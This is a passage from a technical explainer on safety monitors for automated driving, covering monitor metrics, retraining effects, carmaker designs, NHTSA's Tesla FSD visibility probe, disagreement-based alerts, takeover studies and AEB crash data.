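Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the danger the system posed without a monitor, so together they show how much of that danger the monitor removed. Earlier work on checkers used only coverage, which treats each output as either right or wrong. Guerin and colleagues object that a perception system can be partly right, as when it finds three pedestrians out of four, and that missing someone on the pavement matters less than missing someone in the road.

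In a hypothetical test of 10,000 scenes, the main system makes 100 dangerous errors. A monitor raises an alert for 80 of those errors and in 200 scenes that the system got right. If each missed error counts as one unit of harm and each needless alert as one unit of lost progress, then per 10,000 scenes the safety gain is 80, the residual hazard is 20 and the availability cost is 200.

If the engineers lower the monitor's threshold, it catches 95 of the errors but raises 1,500 needless alerts. The safety gain rises to 95 in 10,000 if needless alerts do no harm. But an alert can make the car brake for nothing, which drivers call phantom braking, and the car behind may run into it. If each needless stop does 2% as much harm as a missed error, the safety gain is 76 in 10,000 for the original monitor and 65 for the more sensitive one. The sensitive monitor is worse if a needless stop does more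 than about 1.2% as much harm as a missed error. Dangerous errors are much rarer on real roads than in this example, so the tolerable harm per needless stop would be smaller.

Guerin and colleagues' definitions allow for this, and safety gain can even be negative, meaning that a monitor can make a car more dangerous than it would be without one.

Nobody can calculate the exact averages, because that would take a complete model of the road and everyone on it. Engineers instead estimate them from a set of labelled scenes, with approximate scores for what would happen next, so the estimates are only as good as the choice of scenes. Guerin and colleagues add that a result applies only to the monitor, model and driving conditions tested, and that the same monitoring method may not work as well on another model.

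### When training changes the mistakes

The last point causes trouble whenever a carmaker retrains the driving system, because the system then makes different mistakes while the checker stays the same.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Francesco Terrosi, Lorenzo Strigini and Andrea Bondavalli simulated a car with a learned controller that drove and a separate safety monitor that detected hazardous situations and triggered emergency action. They compared how safely the controller drove by itself, how much the monitor caught, and how safe the two were together at successive stages of the controller's training.

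Further training of the controller could make an unchanged monitor less effective. In some cases the controller alone became safer while the car as a whole became less safe.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Over a long distance, an early controller gets into 1,000 dangerous situations. The monitor resolves 950 of them, a coverage of 95%, and the other 50 end in crashes. Training then eliminates 910 of the situations, mostly simple ones that the monitor was already catching. The monitor resolves 50 of the remaining 90, so its coverage falls to 56%. The controller now gets into 91% fewer dangerous situations, but crashes have fallen only 20%, from 50 to 40.

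Suppose the same training also teaches the controller to drive faster through bends, where the monitor detects obstacles too late, and this causes 20 more crashes. The controller now gets into 110 dangerous situations instead of 1,000, but the car crashes 60 times instead of 50. An engineer who multiplied the 110 situations by the monitor's old miss rate of 5% would have predicted five or six crashes.

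Some training methods could encourage this. A controller that learns to avoid triggering the safety controller, as in the 2022 framework described above, is penalized for the dangers the safety controller detects but possibly not for those it misses. Terrosi and colleagues' study was an initial exploration in simulation and gives no reason to expect the same figures on a road. But it does show that the effect can occur, so a monitor's coverage measured on one software version can't be assumed to hold for the next. Measuring the coverage again is also harder with a safer version, because there are fewer failures to test the monitor on.

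### What the makers describe

Carmakers and their suppliers have announced several designs of this kind, and their own documents are often the only detailed accounts.

Mobileye's True Redundancy design has two channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each builds its own picture of the surroundings, whereas many other designs combine all the sensor data early on. Mobileye argues that keeping the channels apart lets it validate each one separately, with far less driving than a combined system would require. The company then applies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to the planned motion.

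Separating the cameras from the radar and lidar addresses the problem of missed objects, since the radar and lidar can still detect a car that the cameras overlook. The claimed saving in test driving depends on the two channels failing nearly independently. The 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allows for some dependence by multiplying the joint failure rate by a constant, but as the previous section showed, scenes that are hard for both channels can make that constant very large. Mobileye includes the full second channel only in its products for higher levels of automation. SuperVision, its hands-free system for drivers who must keep watching the road, relies mainly on cameras.

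NVIDIA described a different pairing in January 2026 for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car sold with Level 2 functions. An end-to-end model, trained to turn sensor data directly into a driving path, does most of the driving. A classical stack, with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, runs beside it as a safeguard. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that an evaluator decides whether the learned model can handle the situation with confidence and, if not, gives control to the classical stack.

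This resembles Simplex, but the pendulum's monitor compared a measured state with a boundary that its designers had calculated. A switch based on confidence relies instead on an estimate of how far to trust a network's answer, so it may accept a wrong answer that has a high confidence score. "Classical" also describes the planning better than the perception, because any modern stack recognises objects with trained networks. If both stacks use the same cameras, glare can affect both at once.

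The Mercedes CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, is independent evidence of how the car protects its occupants and how its emergency functions perform in standard tests. The rating does not measure how often the two stacks miss the same object, and the makers' public descriptions of the NVIDIA and Mobileye designs do not include that figure either.

Earlier safety reports were similarly vague. In 2018, Törngren and colleagues reviewed those of General Motors and Waymo and found descriptions of duplicated critical systems, diverse sensors and independent collision avoidance, but little about how the cars resolved disagreements between the duplicated channels.

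### Tesla and the camera that checks itself

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that perceives the road only through cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. For the camera-only design, it developed what investigators call a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. This system is an input monitor that relies on the same cameras it checks.

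The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the alleged defect as a failure of the system's "engineering controls to react appropriately" to poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) instead described the alleged defect as the monitor's failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

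By then the investigators had identified nine crashes, including a fatal one on 28 November 2023. The number of vehicles under investigation had grown from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754. In the crashes they reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

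These findings fit a common-cause failure, since thick dust hides the car ahead from the driving network and also removes some of the information the monitor would need to notice that a car is hidden. A camera can detect a saturated image or a general loss of contrast, but if the haze only makes an occupied lane look empty, the monitor may have nothing to detect. The monitor also seems to be learned, since NHTSA asks for the training data and classification thresholds of two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", in its letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

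The driver also has to notice a warning in time. According to the same letter, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency has asked Tesla why, and what testing it did on drivers' ability to respond. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is not looking at the screen may miss a real warning.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Investigators collect crashes and have no record of drives on which the monitor warned in time and the driver took over, so this figure does not measure the monitor's coverage. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes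 uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla publicly presents the camera problem as largely solved. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The term appears to mean that the network uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This might well recover detail from a bright scene, but it seems less likely to help in dense fog or dust, where much of the light from the car ahead never reaches the lens. The agency also quotes broader claims, including a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla also states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

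Musk has defended removing radar on safety grounds, arguing that when radar and cameras disagree, the car cannot determine which is right. Törngren and colleagues raised the same question about disagreeing channels, and phantom braking for bridges shows that it is serious. But removing the radar ends the disagreement without correcting the camera. A monitor that can only warn the driver doesn't need to determine which sensor is right either, because the disagreement is itself a reason to alert the driver to look.

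Tesla gave investigators an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone and has asked for all related material. The document's contents are not public, and the title alone is not enough to infer what Tesla's engineers had found. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked parts of the company's earlier answers, so outsiders cannot check much of its technical case.

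In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the number of correct alerts, false alerts, correct silences and misses for each version of the monitor, which a proper evaluation would need. It also asks what changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of them, including those on needless braking and on "Radar Saves Us".

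An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, but it is not a finding of defect. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October, described the investigation as still under way. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this.

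## Using disagreement between two systems to alert the driver

A car can alert the driver when two complete systems doing the same task give widely different answers, not only when a camera and a radar disagree. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied this idea to Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. They had no access to Autopilot's software, so they designed a method that needs only its output.

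### Comparing two steering angles

The primary system was the first generation of Autopilot, which relied on Mobileye's perception technology. The secondary system was a neural network that Fridman and colleagues trained to turn video of the road directly into a steering angle. Its input was three images covering the last second of driving, each showing what had changed over a third of a second. Of the five kinds of input the researchers tried, this one gave the smallest steering errors, and a single colour frame gave the largest.

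To measure disagreement, the program caps both steering angles at 10 degrees to either side and divides them by 10 to put them on a scale from −1 to 1. It computes their difference 30 times a second and adds up the differences over one second. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the program alerts the driver.

Fridman and colleagues chose a threshold of 10. If Autopilot steers straight ahead while the network steers 5 degrees to the left, each difference is 0.5, so the sum after a full second is 15 and the driver gets an alert. A steady difference of 3 degrees gives a sum of 9 and no alert. Adding over a second keeps a brief twitch in either angle from triggering an alert, but a moderate disagreement has to last for most of that second before it triggers one.

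The researchers also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, with its own dashboard camera and a screen to display warnings. The delay from camera image to screen was less than 200 milliseconds. They reported that the system appeared to work reliably during an evening rush hour, but they didn't count correct and false warnings in their report, so the demonstration shows mainly that the method can run in a moving car.

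The comparison covers only steering. In the night scene from the first section, both systems would steer straight towards the stopped car, so the sum would stay near zero. A monitor for that scene would also have to compare braking or planned speed, but it would still give no alert if both systems missed the car.

### What happened with photographs

Fridman and colleagues first tested the principle on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two well-known networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, classified the images. ResNet, the primary system, got 25.2% wrong and VGG got 29.0% wrong. They disagreed on 23.3% of the images. If a human always classified those correctly, the error rate would fall to 10.7%.

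Most of that improvement came from the human, since averaging the two networks without human help only reduced the error to 24.4%. But disagreement was a good guide to which images the human should see. Sending the same number of images to the human at random would have left an error of 19.3%.

The remaining 10.7% are images on which both networks gave the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7.3% of images (25.2% × 29.0%), even counting images where their wrong answers differed. Fridman and colleagues do not report how often both were wrong, but subtracting their published figures from one another gives the full breakdown.

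| Result | Share of images | Does the human see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% | No |
| ResNet right, VGG wrong | 8.8% | Yes |
| ResNet wrong, VGG right | 5.0% | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 9.5% | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10.7% | No |

Both networks were wrong on 20.2% of the images, nearly three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. When ResNet was wrong, VGG was also wrong about 80% of the time, so the networks mostly failed on the same images, as the theory of correlated failure would suggest. When both were wrong, they gave different answers about half the time. These figures support a weaker claim than that of Fridman and colleagues, who were surprised that two similar networks trained on the same photographs "do not fail the same way".

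Comparing two systems helps less in driving. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so two wrong answers can easily differ. A question such as whether the lane ahead is blocked has only two answers, so two systems that both get it wrong must agree. If the image task had had only two answers and the same pattern of errors, the human would have seen only 13.8% of the cases and the final error rate would have been 20.2%. Steering is between these two cases, because two systems can both steer badly by different amounts.

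The test also assumed that the human is always right. This matters little for photographs, since ResNet was wrong on 62% of the flagged images, so a person would have to get more than 62% of them wrong to reduce accuracy. But a driver has a few seconds at most to respond, and the alert doesn't show which system is wrong or why.

The abstract makes a stronger claim, that disagreement is enough to "arbitrarily improve" accuracy given human supervision. This is true only in that a designer can keep lowering the threshold until the human makes every decision. The abstract of the workshop version, Fridman, Ding and colleagues' *Arguing Machines* (2019), omits "arbitrarily".

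### Why 90.4% accuracy still means many false alarms

For the driving test, Fridman and colleagues used 420 hours of Autopilot driving recorded in 16 Tesla cars. The recordings contained 6,500 disengagements, moments when the driver took back control or Autopilot gave it up. The researchers defined a disengagement period as running from five seconds before each disengagement to one second after it. They sampled one-second windows evenly from disengagement periods and from the rest of the driving, and checked whether the disagreement measure could distinguish the two. With the threshold at 10, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 9.6%, which they reported as an accuracy of 90.4%.

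On the road, disengagement periods make up only a small share of driving time. The paper does not calculate how this affects the monitor's accuracy in use, but its figures allow a rough estimate if both error rates are 9.6%. The disengagement periods total 6,500 × 6 = 39,000 seconds, or about 2.6% of the 1,512,000 seconds in 420 hours. An average hour therefore has 93 seconds in disengagement periods and 3,507 seconds outside them. The monitor would correctly flag 84 of the 93 seconds and wrongly flag 337 of the 3,507, so only about one in five of the 421 flagged seconds would fall in a disengagement period.

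Flagged seconds tend to come in runs, so the driver would hear fewer than 337 separate false alarms an hour. If each run lasted five seconds, there would be about 67, compared with 15 disengagements. Drivers respond less and less to a warning that is usually wrong. For half the flagged seconds to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.6% to about 2.4% with no loss of detections.

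Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. A monitor that never gave an alert would be correct for 97.4% of the seconds in these recordings. *Centaur* (2025) used an estimate of uncertainty in TransFuser, a driving network, to identify the network's failures, with a similar result. As the alert threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy rose from 34.9% to 71.2%, while the share of failures caught fell from 47.2% to 7.4%.

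### What a disengagement measures

Fridman and colleagues also describe the 90.4% figure in two ways in the same paper. According to the abstract, the method predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging. In the evaluation, they treated every disengagement as challenging, and 90.4% is the accuracy on the sampled windows. The 2019 abstract repeats the claim about human labels.

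The distinction matters because drivers switch Autopilot off for many ordinary reasons, such as leaving the highway. In a later MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, annotators found "tricky situations" in 8,729 of 18,928 disengagements (46%). The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* describes these as situations that could theoretically result in a crash. If the earlier recordings had the same share and the monitor flagged tricky and ordinary disengagements equally well, only about one flagged second in eleven would belong to a tricky situation.

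An alert before a tricky disengagement would not necessarily have prevented a crash. According to a reader's summary in Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers in the later study acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of tricky situations. An alert would have added little in those cases. It would help most when the driver has not noticed the danger, but then there may be no disengagement, in which case the alert would count as a false alarm in the 2017 test.

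Some of the measured disagreement may also have come from drivers turning the wheel. In the demonstration car, Fridman and colleagues read the steering angle from the vehicle's data network, and that angle changes when a driver starts to steer. If the recordings used the same signal, part of the disagreement just before a takeover was between the neural network and the driver. Autopilot was no longer steering in the second after the takeover.

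A monitor can also score well by recognising the type of road. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines monitors that predict when a planner's path will differ from the one a human driver took. It rates them by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with such a difference than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn, predicted heading differences of more than 10 degrees with an AUROC of 0.795. These differences are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the high scores largely reflected an ability to tell the two apart. Fridman and colleagues did not report separate results for bends, exits and straight road, which would have shown whether their monitor also relied on road type.

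The second network was also less independent than the phrase "arguing machines" implies. Fridman and colleagues trained it on steering angles recorded while Autopilot was in control, so it learned to imitate the system it was supposed to check. If Autopilot regularly followed the wrong line where a lane splits, the training data would label that line as correct. The network could still usefully detect when Autopilot steered in an unusual way for a given scene, but this is not an independent judgment of how to steer. Training it on human steering would have given it a source of correct answers separate from Autopilot.

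### Disagreement among newer planners

Many research systems now use end-to-end planners, which produce a path for the next few seconds. Engineers can train several versions of a planner, called an ensemble, and use the spread between their paths as a measure of disagreement.

Disagreement between retrained versions of the same planner predicted collisions poorly when Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They retrained parts of two planners, UniAD and VAD, five times each from different random starting points. Using recordings of real drives, they checked whether the spread between the five paths' end points predicted a collision. They counted a collision whenever a planned path came within a metre of another road user. The AUROC was 59.9% for UniAD and 62.7% for VAD, not far above the 50% that guessing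 would give.

The vote did better when each of the five planners checked whether its own path would hit the vehicles and people it had predicted. The score was the share of planners that found a collision. This method reached 81.5% for UniAD and 70.0% for VAD. A single planner running the same check reached 78.6% and 71.6%, so most of the improvement came from the collision check, and the extra planners added little or nothing.

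One probable reason is that planners can disagree harmlessly, such as when one path is slightly faster than another. They can also agree on a dangerous path. This was more likely in this ensemble because Xiong and colleagues kept the planners' perception fixed to save training time, so all five versions worked from the same view of the road. In 10.6% to 20.7% of the collisions, depending on the planner, the car would have hit something the planner had not detected.

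Xiong and colleagues trained their own monitor to recognise collisions from the planner's internal data and the predicted positions of other road users, not from disagreement between two systems. It reached an AUROC of about 90% for both planners, but false alarms remained a problem. At one false alarm every two minutes, it caught between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. Catching 71% to 84% required allowing one every 30 seconds. The researchers do not claim that the monitor is ready for the road, and their 50 minutes of test driving are far too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

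*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) tested a car that took 128 candidate paths from a single network at each moment and braked if their speeds varied too much. On one simulated benchmark, this reduced collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre and raised the overall driving score from 76.4 to 78.1. On a second benchmark with denser traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the score dropped slightly because the car ran out of time on more routes. The scores varied by four to six points between runs, so differences of this size are weak evidence.

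The braking rule also made the car slower on average, which could reduce collisions by itself. Wintel and colleagues tested this by slowing the car everywhere, trying two speed reductions. The larger reduction, 1 km/h, improved the score about as much as the rule but led to more timeouts, which suggests that the rule picked out some of the right moments to brake.

They then looked at the 100 moments of greatest disagreement in one full run of the second benchmark. In 83 of them the car was interacting with other traffic, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction. Only 7 led to collisions, and another 9 involved unsafe behaviour such as cutting across traffic or stopping for no reason. The network also failed to predict some dangerous situations, possibly because its training data covered them too narrowly. All 128 paths come from the same trained network, so a gap in its training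 can affect them all.

### Finding hard scenes after the drive

If 16 of 100 flagged moments involve collisions or unsafe actions, the alarm would annoy drivers, but the flags are useful to engineers looking for a system's weaknesses. Fridman and colleagues described this offline use as the central idea of their work. Engineers would use disagreement to find difficult scenes in ordinary driving and add them to the training data. A reviewer can discard a false alarm in seconds, and nobody has to react in time. The method also works on a system whose code the reviewer cannot inspect.

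By the same rough arithmetic as before, the monitor would flag about 49 of the 420 hours, including nearly 10 of the 11 hours in disengagement periods. The recordings already mark every disengagement, so the new information is in the other 39 hours, when the two systems steered differently and Autopilot stayed on. Some of those moments may be Autopilot mistakes that happened to cause no harm.

Difficult scenes are not always good training material. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares ways of choosing extra driving clips to train a planner. In one setting, clips chosen by uncertainty gave a driving score of 70.8, compared with 72.8 for random clips and 77.4 for the best method. Uncertainty differs slightly from disagreement between two systems, but Wintel and colleagues' findings suggest why either could be a poor guide to choosing clips.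 Some of the spread in their paths appeared to come from other drivers' unpredictability, which more examples cannot remove, and some from errors in the training labels.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses signals other than disagreement to find rare scenes. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset of unusual driving situations, its researchers used hand-written rules and AI models that interpret both images and text to search logs covering millions of miles. They sorted the results into categories such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. This kind of search can find a scene that two driving systems would misjudge in the same way, if someone has thought to look for that type of scene. Disagreement can reveal types of scene that nobody thought to look for, so each method can find some scenes that the other misses.

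Testers can compare simulators in a similar way. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes MultiSim, a tool that runs the same driving model in several simulators. In one scenario, the car failed on a sequence of turns in some simulators but stayed in its lane in others. Conflicting results may come from how a simulator renders the road or models the car, so testers have a reason to examine them before blaming the driving model. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which scenarios would give conflicting results, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89. This could save testers from running every scenario in every simulator.

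## The driver as backup and the machine as backup

An alert helps only if the driver responds correctly in time, and at Level 2 the driver must also step in when no alert comes. With automatic emergency braking (AEB), the machine is the driver's backup instead. Crash records support using the machine as backup much more strongly than relying on the driver as backup.

### What each one adds

An attentive driver has information that a forward camera and radar lack. The driver may hear a siren before the ambulance comes into view, smell smoke, or feel the steering go light on ice. The driver also knows how people behave. Brake lights three cars ahead mean the car directly in front will probably slow down too. A child may run after a ball that rolls out between parked cars, and someone at a side road who is looking the other way may pull out. A learned system can pick up some of these patterns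 from its training data, but a person can often make sense of a scene that resembles nothing in that data.

This understanding helps mostly by giving the driver more time. Suppose the stopped car in the night scene has its hazard lights on, and an attentive driver recognises them from 300 metres away instead of 150. At 70 mph, that adds almost five seconds, enough to slow down gently or change lanes.

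Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can interpret far less of a traffic situation than a driver can, but it monitors the road throughout the drive and can brake hard within a fraction of a second of identifying a hazard. However, it acts late, because a driver approaching a stopped car may be about to steer around it, and a system that braked early would often brake unnecessarily.

### From noticing to braking

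A takeover, in which the driver takes back steering or braking from the automation, has four stages. The driver has to notice something, such as a dark shape in the lane, and then understand that it is a stopped car and that their own car is not slowing for it. Next the driver decides whether to brake or steer, which may require a glance in the mirror, and finally acts, for example by moving a foot to the brake and pressing hard.

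Someone driving without assistance goes through the same stages but never has to wonder what the machine will do. A supervising driver has usually felt the car slow down by itself hundreds of times, so it is natural to wait a moment to see whether it will again.

In the night scene, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds for all four stages travels about 78 metres before braking, and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 70 metres more. That uses up 148 of the 150 metres available. Any further delay leads to a crash, and the impact speed rises quickly as the delay grows.

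| Time before braking starts | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 72 m | Stops about 2 m short |
| 3.0 seconds | 56 m | Hits the car at 31 mph |
| 3.5 seconds | 40 m | Hits the car at 45 mph |
| 4.8 seconds | 0 m | Hits the car at 70 mph |

A driver who waits one second to see whether adaptive cruise control will brake moves from the first row to the third.

Suppose the car has an AEB system that brakes equally hard, but starts only 1.5 seconds before the expected impact. At 70 mph, braking starts 47 metres from the stopped car and the moving car hits it at about 40 mph, with two-thirds of the crash energy removed. At 40 mph, braking starts 27 metres away and the car needs 23 metres to stop, so there is no crash. In the night scene, the system would start braking 3.3 seconds after the stopped car came into view, so it would help any driver who took longer than that to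 brake. But it would first have to recognise the stopped car, and Ford does not expect current systems to do that in such a scene.

### Takeovers with and without a request

Most takeover experiments study requested takeovers, in which the car tells the driver to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and they took longer when they had been busy with another task. Because they had no reason to hurry, these times are a poor guide to emergencies, but they show how widely people differ when they can choose their own pace.

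In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave distracted drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With five seconds, the drivers decided sooner but generally handled the manoeuvre worse. Measuring only the time until the driver first touches the wheel would therefore make the shorter warning look better. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when the request came as a sound or vibration, and slower when the request was only visual or there was none.

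In a silent failure, the driver gets no request to take over. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this with real cars on a test track. Participants supervised an automated car that drove reliably behind another vehicle for about half an hour. That vehicle then pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. The experimenters had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

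These drivers completed the first stage, noticing the object, but failed at the second, realising in time that they had to act. The study took place on a test track rather than a highway, and some participants may have trusted the experimenters to keep them safe. Even so, the result suggests that tracking a driver's gaze with a camera is not enough to confirm that the driver is ready to act.

### What crash records show about AEB

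The largest studies of AEB come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which combines carmakers' equipment records with US police reports. According to NHTSA's web page *PARTS*, the US Department of Transportation funds the partnership, carmakers and NHTSA direct it by consensus, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses the data. The carmakers therefore have a say in research on their own products, and the published results do not compare carmakers with each other.

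PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023 and crashes in 16 states. Because some cars spend more time in traffic than others, the analysts compared crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead, which automatic emergency braking (AEB) should help prevent, with crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which AEB should hardly affect. If cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 50 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars without AEB do so 100 times for every 100, the estimated reduction from AEB is 50%.

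The method would overstate AEB's benefit if AEB often braked needlessly and caused other drivers to hit the car from behind, because those extra crashes would increase the count of control crashes. PARTS reports that comparisons using vehicles' actual mileage support its choice of control crash.

Cars with AEB had 49.1% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, after adjustment for the driver, the road and the vehicle. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with at least a moderate injury and 41.8% for those with a serious or fatal one. The reduction for serious and fatal crashes may be smaller because the worst crashes tend to happen at high speed, where a system that brakes late can only soften the impact. The overall reduction rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023.

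Almost every recent car has AEB, so there are few cars of the same age without it to compare against. Newer cars also crash less for other reasons, and PARTS subtracted an estimate of that effect for model years from 2020 onwards. Its data showed only whether a car was built with AEB, not whether the driver had switched it off, so a working system may prevent more crashes than the reported average.

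All the cars with AEB also had forward collision warning. Carscoops reports that in an earlier PARTS study, warnings alone cut these crashes by 16%, while warnings and AEB together cut them by 49%. The two groups of cars may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. A warning works only if the driver understands it, decides what to do and acts, whereas AEB can brake without the driver.

PARTS's latest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), found that cars with AEB still crash unusually often on curves, on snow and ice, and among older drivers. For each road surface, it lists the share of cars with AEB among those that hit the vehicle ahead and among those hit from behind. A rough calculation from these shares gives a reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead of about 58% on dry roads, 54% on wet roads and 25% on snow or slush. The same calculation gives 58% in daylight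 and 49% on unlit roads at night. These figures are useful only for comparison with one another because they lack the statistical adjustments behind the 49.1%. Without those adjustments, the overall reduction would be about 57%.

The difference on snow may be due to poor grip rather than a failure of AEB's sensors, because a car that brakes at the right moment can still slide into the vehicle ahead. PARTS describes its findings as associations and notes that AEB may be more common or less common in snowy regions than elsewhere.

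PARTS's earlier estimates put the reduction at 52.3% for drivers under 25 and only 35.3% for those aged 75 or over. This pattern is harder to explain, because drivers with slower reactions ought to benefit more from AEB. PARTS suggests older drivers may more often face situations that AEB handles poorly, such as another car moving into their lane, but calls this speculative.

AEB is also far less effective at protecting people outside cars. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that the pedestrian version reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%. When someone steps out from behind a parked van, both the driver and the machine have very little time to react.

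Insurance claims show smaller effects, partly because they include many kinds of crash that AEB cannot prevent. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an insurers' research body, studied Mazda models from 2015 to 2023 with different sets of features, as Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes. Cars with AEB alone had 13% fewer property damage claims, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

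### What they show about partial automation

Partial automation could also prevent crashes. A car that always keeps its distance should need fewer emergency stops, and one that stays in the middle of its lane should seldom leave the road. But cars with these features nearly always have AEB too, so researchers have to measure what partial automation adds beyond AEB.

The Nissan Rogue was a good car to study because, as HLDI notes in its study of the car, it got adaptive cruise control before it got ProPILOT Assist, its partial automation system. In 2021, HLDI analysed insurance claims. Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at HLDI's sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), later analysed police reports from 17 states. IIHS (2024) describes both analyses, and the table shows their results for Rogues from 2017 to 2019.

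| Equipment | Property damage claims | Crashes into the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and AEB | 8% lower | 49% lower |
| Adaptive cruise control as well | No further reduction | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist as well | No further reduction | 62% lower |

The crash figures compare each group with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features. Taken at face value, the last two rows mean that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed into the vehicle ahead about 17% less often than those with only adaptive cruise control and AEB. Drivers use partial automation mostly on highways, so a real benefit should be larger there, but when Cicchino examined highways separately from other roads, she found the same apparent benefit on slower roads. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT's lane centring works only when there is a vehicle to follow.

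She concluded that something else about the cars or their drivers was probably responsible. Headlights were one possibility, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For BMWs from 2013 to 2017, neither lane departure prevention alone nor its combination with partial automation had a significant effect on lane departure crashes. She could not test the BMW system's effect on crashes into the vehicle ahead, because the cars with partial automation also had a more advanced AEB system.

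Cicchino's *Convenience or safety system?* (2024) measured crashes per mile travelled, which is more direct than PARTS's method. But neither Cicchino nor HLDI knew whether the automation was on at the time of a crash, and this could hide a real benefit. Suppose 10% of a car's crashes would happen on trips with the system on, and the system prevents 30% of those. The car's total would fall by only 3%, which these studies could easily miss. Restricting the analysis to highways reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

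The cars were also five to eleven years old when IIHS published its findings, and newer systems may perform better. Driving records provide some evidence of a benefit. In a field study of Cadillac drivers, LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) found that hard braking was less common with General Motors' Super Cruise engaged than with manual driving or adaptive cruise control in similar conditions. Less hard braking might mean fewer dangerous situations, although drivers choose when to engage the system and may prefer to do so in calm traffic.

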